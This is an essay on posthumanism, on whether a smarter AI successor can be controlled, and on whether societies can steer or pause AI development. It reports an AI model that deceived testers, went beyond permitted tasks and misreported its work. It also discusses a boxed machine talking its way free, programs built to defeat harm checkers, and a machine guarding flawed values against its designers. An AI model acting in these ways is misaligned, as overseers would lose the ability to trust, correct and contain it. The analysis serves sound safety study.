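In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden denied that posthumans would be uninterpretable in principle. He argued that if humans could never understand something, that inability would have to be part of a human essence. He rejects essences, so he concludes that there is no fixed set of things that humans can't understand. This doesn't follow, because goldfish can't learn algebra whether or not they have an essence. By 2018, however, Roden was arguing that a hyperplastic agent would be uninterpretable to us if the anti-reductionist premise holds.

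Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. He writes that hyperplastics would be uninterpretable to "discursive creatures", who understand one another through language and reasons, but not necessarily to everyone. On this reading, the later claim is about one set of concepts, and the earlier claim is that people needn't always be limited to that set. Someone who altered herself enough might find other concepts that let her interpret hyperplastics.

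That makes the two claims consistent, but it somewhat weakens the way out of the impasse. To understand a hyperplastic agent, people might have to stop thinking in terms of what anyone believes or wants. It is hard to see how they could then tell us whether the agent's existence was good in any sense we care about now. They would be like Paul's vampires, except that they might no longer have the concept of enjoyment.

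Another difficulty is that Roden's thesis, as he admits, has no criteria for when a disconnection has occurred. As Roden describes it, a hyperplastic agent needn't keep anything constant except its hyperplasticity, so there might be agents that nobody could recognise as agents. Waiting for posthumans to appear and then evaluating them would hardly work if people couldn't tell when any had appeared.

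This tension can only be partly resolved. Observers could recognise and start to study a machine industry that kept going for decades without human help. So Roden's method might work for fairly familiar posthumans, but it fails for the strangest ones, which gave rise to the impasse.

### Bounded posthumanism

Some philosophers think there are limits to how strange posthumans could be. Roden calls their view "bounded posthumanism" and contrasts it with his own "unbounded" version, on which nobody can know what posthuman agents would be like without making some. According to the bounded view, every agent has to meet certain conditions, and any agent that knows it is an agent can work out what those conditions are. Humans know that they are agents, so they can work out the conditions that posthumans would also have to meet.

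For Wennemann, who follows Kant, the condition is being a person who can answer to reasons. The philosopher Robert Brandom has a theory of why thought itself might require this. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but when a person calls a ball red, others treat her as committed to its being coloured and can ask what entitles her to say so. Brandom thinks that having a belief consists in having commitments and entitlements like these. On his view, a frog believes that a fly is near only in the sense that we interpret it as believing this. Not all beliefs can depend on an interpreter in this way, because interpreters need beliefs of their own, and the creatures that have them are those that hold one another to norms of reasoning.

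If Brandom is right, any posthuman that really thinks could in principle explain itself to us. His condition also needn't be a prejudice in favour of our own species. Wolfendale (2018), in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, wants to free reason from the animal in which it first developed. He credits Kant with the idea that a knower is anything with the status of being responsible for getting things right, whatever it is made of, and that could include a machine.

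Roden objects that Brandom can't explain where the norms come from. Brandom accepts that animals without language came first, so creatures that couldn't yet think must have started to treat actions as correct or incorrect. One of his simple models is a ticket-taker who gives tickets their authority by letting in people who have them. But if she has no thoughts, only a habit of opening the door, her behaviour fits countless rules, such as "admit anyone with a ticket", "admit anyone with a ticket who was born within five miles", or even "admit nobody", if she keeps making mistakes. If we say that she has a particular rule in mind, we assume the ability to think that the theory was supposed to explain. We could instead say that the right rule is the one a good interpreter would choose, but then we have to explain what makes an interpreter good.

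Roden claims only that explaining thought by interpretation is unilluminating, not that it is false. Even if Brandom can't explain how norms began, every thinker might still need them. But bounded posthumanism also requires that we can *know* this about all possible agents, and an unfinished theory of how humans came to reason isn't enough for that.

Another version of the bounded view appeals to experience. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Posthuman Life*, posthumans might have to share a common world with us, in which case their interpretation of it would differ from ours but still be accessible. Roden answers that people don't understand even their own experience well enough to set limits on anyone else's. He points out, for example, that time seems to flow continuously but we can't check this by paying closer attention, just as we can't remember very fine differences in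 colour.

The bounded view might also be true only because of how it defines an agent. Suppose a self-maintaining machine took over the world's power stations and nobody could reason with it. Brandom's followers could say, perhaps correctly, that it wasn't a real agent and had no beliefs of its own, but people would still have to deal with it. And even if every posthuman responded to reasons, that would make them intelligible but not necessarily good, since historians can also understand the reasons that slave traders gave one another.

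### Judging by human values

People may be able to judge a posthuman future without seeing it from the posthumans' point of view. Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that some values are relative to a species, so members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Posthumans might therefore be right to prize their lives even though humans are right to reject such lives for themselves. On this view, people can turn down radical enhancement without knowing what it is like, because it threatens the experiences and relationships that make human lives worth living.

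This is a good reply to someone who thinks we must become posthuman because posthumans would be glad of the change. A woman who loves her family has no reason to swap it for another, even if she knows she would love the new one just as much.

Judging by human values is less helpful when the question is whether to *create* posthumans, since those values already cover other kinds of beings. Most people think that a dog's pain matters, though they don't know what it is like to smell the world as a dog does. If a machine might suffer, a person who judges entirely by human values still has to ask whether it does, which brings her back to the impasse. Roden makes the related point that favouring humans over the other creatures we know about wouldn't rule out that some possible posthumans deserve moral consideration.

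Humans also disagree about what human values imply, and some transhumanists want radical enhancement very much. Agar's boundary between species, the inability to have children together, does not seem to be the right boundary for values either. If a genetic change prevented a group of people from having children with everyone else but did not affect their minds, they would still care about the same things as their neighbours. Agar's argument depends on a shared way of living and feeling, which can change a little in each generation. People could then accept every step towards a posthuman life by the values they held at the time, and end up with a life that their great-grandparents would have refused.

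## Whether a smarter successor can be controlled

Even after people decided which posthuman futures they wanted, they would still need a way to make posthumans behave accordingly. Good left much of this problem to the machine itself, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

This condition is close to circular. People can trust a machine's advice about controlling it only if the machine is honest and willing to help, and such a machine is already under control in the way that matters most. Still, a machine might be docile at first while nobody knows how to keep it that way, and its advice could then be valuable. People could also test some of the advice themselves.

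Vinge thought that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits, and that Good had missed this most disturbing consequence. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices, physically or by rules, and examine their results safely. Vinge argued against confinement by asking us to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. One of their days would give us about 2,700 years of thinking time. He thought we would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set us free.

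His argument assumes that the masters act on advice they can't fully check. If they asked only for answers that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, the prisoner would have far fewer ways to trick them. But people would build such a machine because they wanted things like new medicines and economic plans, which can take years to check.

Vinge had a different objection to built-in rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind. That is a reason to expect people not to use the rules, but it doesn't show that a machine would break them.

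### Four kinds of control

*On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the car acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | The passenger's words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | The passenger's words and common sense |
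| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | What the passenger probably wants |
| Delegated | Without waiting for an order, stops at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good | What the car thinks is best for the passenger |

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control offers both complete safety and complete human control. A machine that always obeys is unsafe because people sometimes give foolish or malicious orders. A machine that overrules bad orders is safer, but then people aren't fully in charge. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor human control.

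Yampolskiy also tries to prove that explicit control fails by its own standard, using the order "Disobey!" as a counterexample. A machine that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys has done what the order said. He concludes that the machine is out of control either way.

The paradox shows that nobody can carry out this particular order, not that anyone has lost control of the machine. A calculator told to divide by zero displays an error message and goes on adding correctly. A machine could likewise reply that the order makes no sense and then obey the next one. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) treat the result more cautiously in *Impossibility Results in AI*, where their table of impossibility theorems lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions" and marks the proof as not rigorous.

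Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us, so the machine would be serving a different group, which might even conclude that nobody should have children. That is a serious worry if the machine extrapolates a long way. But Yampolskiy also claims, wrongly, that a superintelligent adviser would be of little use unless its values differed from ours. A client and her accountant may both want a low, legal tax bill, and the accountant is still useful because he knows more about tax.

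Safety and control do conflict in general, but the conflict has little to do with superintelligence. If every driver has complete control of a car, even a simple one, some can run people over. Societies deal with this by limiting what each person can do. Passengers in a lift can choose the floor but can't open the doors between floors, and the lift is still under human control. A machine that refused to help a murderer would similarly be keeping within limits that humans chose. The special problem with a superintelligence is that people might not be able to make it keep to any limits at all, and the trade-off between safety and obedience is not evidence about whether they could.

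### Why no program can check every program

A different argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Henry Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written, so an algorithm can still easily tell whether a program has more than 100 lines.

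Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this to harm. (A journal published a later version in 2021.) They start from the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always tell which is which. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, which could examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether running it would harm people.
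2. Take any program, T, that can't affect the outside world. We want to know whether T ever stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs for ever.
5. So the harm checker's verdict on the new program would tell us whether T stops.
6. This would work for every T, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that to be impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

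For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and the harmful step might be opening a dam's floodgates. Mathematicians have tried since the eighteenth century to find out whether such a number exists. A perfect harm checker would have to answer that question to decide whether the program was dangerous.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more direct way to defeat a checker. An adversary writes a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if it is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way.

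These proofs concern machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But a computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

The theorem is sound, but "cannot be contained" is a much stronger claim than the one it proves. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act the rest of the time. A more cautious checker could also block any program it can't classify as harmful or harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program, such as one that blocks everything. The difficulty is building one that also approves enough programs to be useful, and the theorem doesn't establish how many harmless programs it would have to block.

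People can also settle particular cases without a method for all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, the best five-state program found so far dated from 1989, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which five-state programs stop and confirmed the 1989 record. That is encouraging, but the proof came 35 years after the record, and any AI system is far more complicated than these programs.

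### Programs designed to be checked

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but emphasise that it is about *arbitrary* programs. Engineers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways they have proved will preserve safety, rather than having to determine whether whatever program they are given is safe. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all guaranteed to be safe.

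One of their examples is a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. The raw output could be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the designer adds a final step that squeezes every number into that range. Everyone can then be certain that the output lies between 0 and 1, even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

Melo and colleagues propose to do the same with safety. A "judge" program would examine each output and replace any it rejected with a harmless one. The method works for any system that is certain to finish its computation, but the guarantee depends on how well the judge recognises harm. Nobody has written a program that can do this, and harm is harder to define than a number between 0 and 1. If the output were a plan for reorganising a country's food supply, the judge would have to predict the plan's effects.

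The guarantee also weakens when a system acts repeatedly, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A language model that writes one reply always stops if its designers limit the reply's length. The same model may never stop if it runs in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many, such as a thousand small bank transfers that together empty an account. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes it possible to check the system again but limits what it can do.

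Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because in 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core written in the general-purpose language C, does what its specification requires. The point about the world is much stronger, because seL4's specification describes what happens inside a computer, and nobody has a comparable specification for leaving humanity unharmed.

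Another problem is that developers train today's leading AI systems instead of building them from proven components. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, then test the result. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and people wrote each line for a reason they could explain. No one can give such reasons for most of the numbers in a trained model. So the reply shows that a checkable superintelligence might be possible, but it gives little reason to think that one built with current methods would be checkable.

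Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results like Rice's theorem rule out 100% guarantees of security. This seems right in practice for trained systems, but it leaves open whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a billion, which would call for very different decisions.

### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

The designers of a machine smarter than themselves can't approve each of its actions in advance, because in complicated domains they can't predict its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that whoever approves a smarter successor has to do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. This applies to a machine designing its own replacement as much as to a human engineer.

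Designers who can't predict a smarter successor's actions can still check general statements about them. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't list the moves it would make, but they could check that it would make only legal ones and that it preferred positions where it was winning. In the mathematical theory of agents that build other agents, the successor's actions also appear only in statements about all possible actions, such as "the successor will take an action only after finding good reason to think it serves the goal".

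Control therefore has to come mostly from the AI's design and initial values. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who consider this the one key advantage humans have. Unlike a prison guard, who has to deal with whatever prisoners he gets, the designers of an AI decide what goals it will have.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways a machine's designers can fail. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, it works as they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. Training makes technical failure more likely, because developers choose the examples and rewards but don't write down the resulting values. Rewarding answers that people like might produce a machine that aims to tell the truth or one that aims to be liked, and the two would behave identically until the truth was unwelcome.

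### Whether the values would last

Even perfect initial values would be of limited use if the machine lost them while redesigning itself. There is fairly good reason to think it would try to keep them, because an agent judges a proposed change by the values it has now. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her happy but indifferent to her children, because she cares about them now. Likewise, a machine that wanted to protect people should reject any redesign that would make it stop wanting to protect them.

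If the designers gave the machine slightly wrong values by mistake, it would have the same reason to protect those values, including from the designers.

A machine might also want to keep its values without knowing how. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, points out that if humans have a control problem when they switch on something more powerful than themselves, so does an AI that switches on a more powerful AI. A careless machine might build a successor anyway and lose its values, but a cautious one might refuse until it had solved the control problem, which would slow an intelligence explosion.

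Logic is one obstacle to controlling a smarter successor. According to Löb's theorem, as Brcic and Yampolskiy put it informally, a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. Suppose a machine approved successors only if it could prove that everything they would ever prove was true. It couldn't approve a successor that reasoned from the same axioms. It might approve one with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. The obvious alternative is to accept very good evidence instead of proof, as engineers do, but this leaves some risk with each new successor.

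The total risk of corrupted values depends on the risk at each redesign and on how that risk changes over generations. If each redesign has a 1% chance of corrupting the values, the chance of at least one corruption is about 39% over the 49 generations in the example of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. At 0.1% per redesign, it is about 5%. If the risk starts at 1% but halves with each generation, because smarter machines are better at checking their successors, the total stays below 2% however many generations there are. But the risk could also grow, since smarter machines might attempt more radical redesigns.

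In similar terms, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of impossibility would have to show either that no AI can keep its goals knowably stable, with a low total chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification, or that no AI can keep aiming at what its programmers intended as its picture of the world changes. The second problem could arise if a machine with the goal of protecting "people" had to decide whether a copy of someone's brain running on a computer is a person. The wording of its goal could stay the same, but what it protected would depend on the answer.

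No one has produced such a proof. Yudkowsky thought stable goals were possible in principle but difficult in practice. He said that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims to have proved something close to the impossibility result. He replies to Melo and colleagues that checking a finite system certifies it only as it is now. He then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can tell from a system's present safety whether it will still be safe after a modification. In his view, a certificate can last only if the system's behavior has stopped changing, and having one AI supervise another just moves the problem to the supervisor.

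Like the theorem it relies on, this result covers arbitrary systems and arbitrary changes. A designer could let a machine rewrite everything except the final step that keeps its output between 0 and 1. The machine's behaviour might change every day, but its output would stay in that range. Gumbau Mezquita fairly treats such protective layers as a sacrifice of generality, but the sacrifice may be worth making. A better objection is that a superintelligence might remove or get around the fixed part, and a proof about its software wouldn't cover everything it could persuade people to do.

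### Evidence from present systems

No existing system is known to redesign itself without human help, so the available evidence concerns ordinary new versions of AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done.

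The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before a task was complete, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems found it hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. The two conflict because a model that has learned to overcome obstacles may treat a limit it should respect like a fault it should work around. If a program asks for a password the model doesn't have, for example, that could be either.

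This is a clear case of a more capable successor being harder to keep within limits, as Yampolskiy would predict. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had not yet found the cause, so a different training method might avoid the problem. The company also noticed the problem before the release, which would be much harder with a successor whose work people couldn't follow.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, is more encouraging. In it, AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models, including deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with them. The agents reduced all ten with little loss of the models' general ability. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the models' original scores and perfect ones,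 depending on the behaviour. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

In one part of the study, Anthropic gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, the job of improving an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a model can sometimes improve the behaviour of a more capable one.

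But the difference in ability was modest, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, so people already knew what good behaviour looked like. A tester can easily catch a model lying about the capital of France, but if a superintelligence described a new kind of reactor and called it safe, perhaps nobody could tell whether it was lying. The weaker model would then have no score to improve.

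*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how alignment could fail when each generation of AI helps to align the next. Even if no machine tries to sabotage the research, it might look convincing but contain errors that neither the humans nor the machines notice. This would be worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can decide not to build the next machine.

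Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. That experiment would be the closest present equivalent to testing whether values survive self-modification. Researchers could now train a model to be honest, spend months training it to write software or run a business, and then measure its honesty again. If the model became less honest, there would be little reason to expect a machine's values to last through dozens of redesigns. Continued honesty would be modest evidence that they could, since humans would still have chosen all the training.

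## Whether societies can steer or stop the process

People could control the process by deciding not to build a more capable successor until they are sure they can keep it within limits. Vinge doubted that anyone had this control, because of competition. Some philosophers of technology are just as doubtful, but because they think technology as a whole drives itself and would escape control even without rival companies or countries.

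### Technology that drives itself

Jacques Ellul, a French historian and sociologist, gave the classic version of the view that societies cannot control technology in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant every method that people have rationally designed to be as efficient as possible, including machines and ways of running an office, a school or an election. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* sets out the features that he thought put technique beyond control. Once people can measure which method is most efficient, they adopt it almost automatically. Each method makes others possible, and they come to depend on one another, so nobody can remove one without disturbing the rest. Ellul wrote that technique "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation".

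Even attempts to limit technique tend to add to it. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, give the example of acid rain. Power stations caused it, and the response was to fit their chimneys with cleaning equipment and set up emissions trading.

Hanks and Hanks also consider the obvious objection that regulation sometimes works. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, helped start a movement that led to new US laws on clean air and water and an agency to enforce them. They reply on Ellul's behalf that people can govern particular technologies while the system as a whole keeps moving forward, like a ratchet. Ellul accepted that people can govern particular technologies, and even campaigned to protect a stretch of the French coast from mass tourism.

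That concession matters because people could then prevent a succession by governing only the few technologies that could produce a successor, without governing technique as a whole, much as a country can ban one pesticide and go on farming. Prevention would be harder if a successor could come from almost any general advance in chips and software, because people would then have to restrain a large part of the system at once.

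The reply also makes Ellul's thesis hard to test, since every success of regulation counts either as a local exception or as more technique. One prediction from his era failed. The political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, quotes an enthusiast who thought it obvious that supersonic airliners would follow the Boeing 747, and that still faster ones would come later. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but nothing replaced it, and airliners today fly no faster than the 747 did. Ellul could say that supersonic flight lost because it wasted fuel, but governments had also made a political decision to ban sonic booms over land, which closed most of the possible routes.

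Political decisions also push technologies forward. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, says that he tends to play down the role of governments and firms in innovation, and points out that the American military paid for early electronic computers and the network that became the internet. Congress helped the nuclear power industry in 1957 by capping companies' liability for a major accident, because, according to Hanks and Hanks, full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. They take this as a sign of technology overriding social resistance, but it is at least as good evidence that the industry needed a law Congress could have refused to pass. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, argues that describing technology as an agent with its own aims hides the people and interests behind technological change.

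Roden tries to repair Ellul's theory in *In and Out of Control*. He separates its claim that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency from its claim about the conditions under which technique escapes control, and he thinks the two conflict. Technique can grow as Ellul describes only if people can copy it into new settings and use it differently there. But a method that can move between settings like this has no fixed purpose, and so nothing to be efficient at. In the early printing shops described in *Technique and Control*, the press was equally good at producing official documents for states and churches and material calling for their overthrow.

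Roden therefore drops only the claim about efficiency. He accepts that technique may feed its own growth and be as uncontrollable as Ellul thought, but denies that it imposes any particular set of values. In his 2018 paper, Roden writes that the planet's technology isn't even a monster governed by efficiency, because its growth serves no end. His version is less gloomy than Ellul's but also less informative. Ellul could forecast a society that sacrifices everything else to efficiency, whereas Roden's theory is compatible with almost any outcome.

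Copying doesn't always put a technique beyond control, however. Roden himself says that techniques depend on particular mechanisms to replicate, and some mechanisms are much easier to restrict than others. The basic design of a fission bomb has been public for decades, but few countries have built one, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. With advanced AI, the models are easy to copy but the chips are hard to make. Someone who stole a one-terabyte model could send it over a fast connection in about a quarter of an hour. But a factory for the chips that run it takes years to build, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government that wanted to slow the process would therefore do better to monitor the chips than the models.

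### Capital as a runaway process

The British philosopher Nick Land has the most extreme view of the three. In his account, commerce pays for industry and industry expands commerce, in a loop that reinforces itself without limit. Land writes in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that mankind is the process's "temporary host, not its master." According to *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article about his philosophy, he sees capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. On this view, machine intelligence is part of the same process rather than a new danger that capitalism happens to produce, and the process becomes more autonomous as the loop tightens.

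The word "accelerationism" comes from Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea. According to e-flux, he used it for thinkers of the 1970s who hoped to turn capitalism against itself by pushing it past its limits. Some later writers wanted to keep the technological acceleration but get rid of capitalism. Land replies that anything able to sustain the acceleration would necessarily be capital.

That reply shows what is wrong with the theory. If capital is by definition whatever accelerates, then "nobody can slow capital down" is partly a matter of how Land uses the word. When a government slows something down, he can call the slowdown a temporary compensation. A self-reinforcing loop also needn't run away. When a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls, somebody can turn down the amplifier. In the growth model of an intelligence explosion, progress can still slow when AI improves AI, if each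 improvement is hard enough to find.

Land's point about time is better, and it doesn't depend on his theory of capital. He observes that people assume they will always have as much time to make a decision as they once did. He thinks this time is shrinking, and that public debate about acceleration is starting "just in time to be too late".

### Technological drift

Winner takes the worry about control seriously but rejects the idea that technology follows an unstoppable law. He describes most technological change as "drift", in which many people make sensible choices for narrow reasons and nobody chooses the result.

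Winner's best example is a study by Pertti Pelto of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area in the 1960s for fishing trips, and the herders soon adopted the machines because they made the annual roundup much faster. They no longer needed to spend the winter close to their animals, so the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the snowmobile chases strained pregnant females. Families had to find cash for machines and fuel, and many sold their animals and gave up herding. A highly equal society very quickly became unequal. Winner writes that the herders "never knew what hit them", even though they had known exactly what they wanted from a snowmobile.

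Winner also explains why drift is hard to reverse. People who adopt a technology have to supply everything it needs. Cars need roads, fuel and repair shops, and once people have built their homes and jobs around driving, anyone who proposes closing the roads sounds mad. Winner calls this the technological imperative, and it requires only that people want to keep what they already rely on.

He concludes that modern societies are sleepwalking, which leaves open that they could wake up. He argues that new technologies shape people's lives as thoroughly as laws do, but that nobody debates them the way people debate laws. He has little faith in ordinary regulation, because deciding whether to use a technology matters far more than setting rules for how to use it. Regulators may do no more than put "a more elegant administrative facade" on arrangements that stay the same.

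The history of cars only partly supports Winner. Cities remained dependent on driving despite rules about seat belts and exhaust fumes. But deaths per mile on American roads have fallen by over 90% since the 1920s, partly because of safety rules. For a posthuman succession, Winner's emphasis seems right. Whether to build machines that can do without people matters more than any rule about how to operate them, since the rules depend on people's ability to enforce them.

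### The Collingridge dilemma

Good intentions may not be enough to control a technology. As David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a technology is easiest to change before people know what it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose people need K years to discover a technology's harmful effects and another R years to agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose also that after E years the technology is too deeply embedded to change. The response comes in time only if

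$$K + R < E$$

If a technology's harm takes five years to discover, the response takes four and the technology becomes entrenched after twelve, there are three years to spare. If the technology develops and spreads ten times as fast, it becomes entrenched after 1.2 years. A response that still takes four years would then come too late, even if somebody discovered the harm on the first day.

Societies don't automatically respond faster when technology speeds up. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed on a treaty to limit them. The response succeeded, partly because manufacturers could switch to other gases. But if AI progress became ten times faster, advances that would have taken 13 years would take about 16 months.

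AI might also speed up the response by analysing evidence or drafting laws, but elections, court cases and negotiations still have to move at a pace people can follow. Winner points out that democracies also respond late because they rely on interest groups to object to harmful changes, and people who don't yet know that a technology will hurt them don't form a group until it is too late to prevent the harm.

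Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Winner lists similar rules, though without much confidence in them: people should be able to understand and alter the systems they use, and should avoid those that make them more dependent. Such rules help most when applied early, since they don't require anyone to know which harm will occur. Societies can also save time by doing some of the work in advance, for example by passing a law that automatically halts a project if its tests reach a stated result.

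### The competition argument

None of this helps if each developer expects the others to carry on. Suppose that two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. In each box, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the strongest version of Vinge's reason for thinking that progress is unavoidable.

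Verification changes the game. Suppose that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a company that secretly races, early enough for the other to start racing too. A cheat who gets caught then receives 1 instead of 4, so cheating is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 on average. The company that kept its word gets 0.8:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A races | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

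If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too. But if B races, A still does better by racing, so verification makes a joint pause stable but doesn't guarantee that one will start. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is greater than one in eight. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, A would need to think B more likely than not to pause. If they caught fewer than a third, A would do better by racing whatever B did.

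The first table also assumes that winning the race is good for the winner. Suppose instead that a company racing alone gets 4 if it can control what it builds and −6 if it can't. With a 20% chance of losing control, its average payoff falls to 2, and pausing is better for A whenever B pauses, even with no inspectors. With a 5% chance, the average is 3.5, and racing is better again. A company that thinks the risk is small can therefore break a pause that everyone else wants. This becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. If five companies each independently had an 80% chance of keeping a pause, the chance that all five would keep it is about 33%.

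Expectations matter so much in these games that believing an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Vaccari says this of the singularity, which he calls a belief that drives technological change. Winner gives a similar example from the historian Barbara Tuchman. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm had just ordered Germany's armies to mobilise when he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, so he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the arrangements had taken a year to prepare, but Tuchman cites evidence that the advance could have been stopped.

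### Cases of restraint

Scientists have sometimes paused research they thought might be dangerous. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

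The pause lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote the rules that replaced it into its guidelines in 1976. It could enforce them because it paid for much of the research in the United States and could withdraw its money. Martin Cline, a doctor, lost federal grants for trying gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many chose to follow them. The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

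Human reproductive cloning is a case of lasting restraint. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. The United States never passed a federal ban, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and a doctor who accepted such odds with human mothers would face ruin. Few people want a cloned child, and a country that allowed cloning would gain no advantage over its neighbours, so racing alone was never worth the 4 it earns in the game.

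Even a strong taboo can fail to stop one determined person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before their birth, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The harm was limited to a few children because edited embryos don't copy themselves. A single breach involving self-copying software or self-maintaining machines might be impossible to contain.

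Japan's restrictions on firearms lasted until the payoffs changed. Hanks and Hanks describe how its rulers suppressed guns while the country was largely isolated, because guns undermined the warrior class. Japan resumed gun production in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers became a threat.

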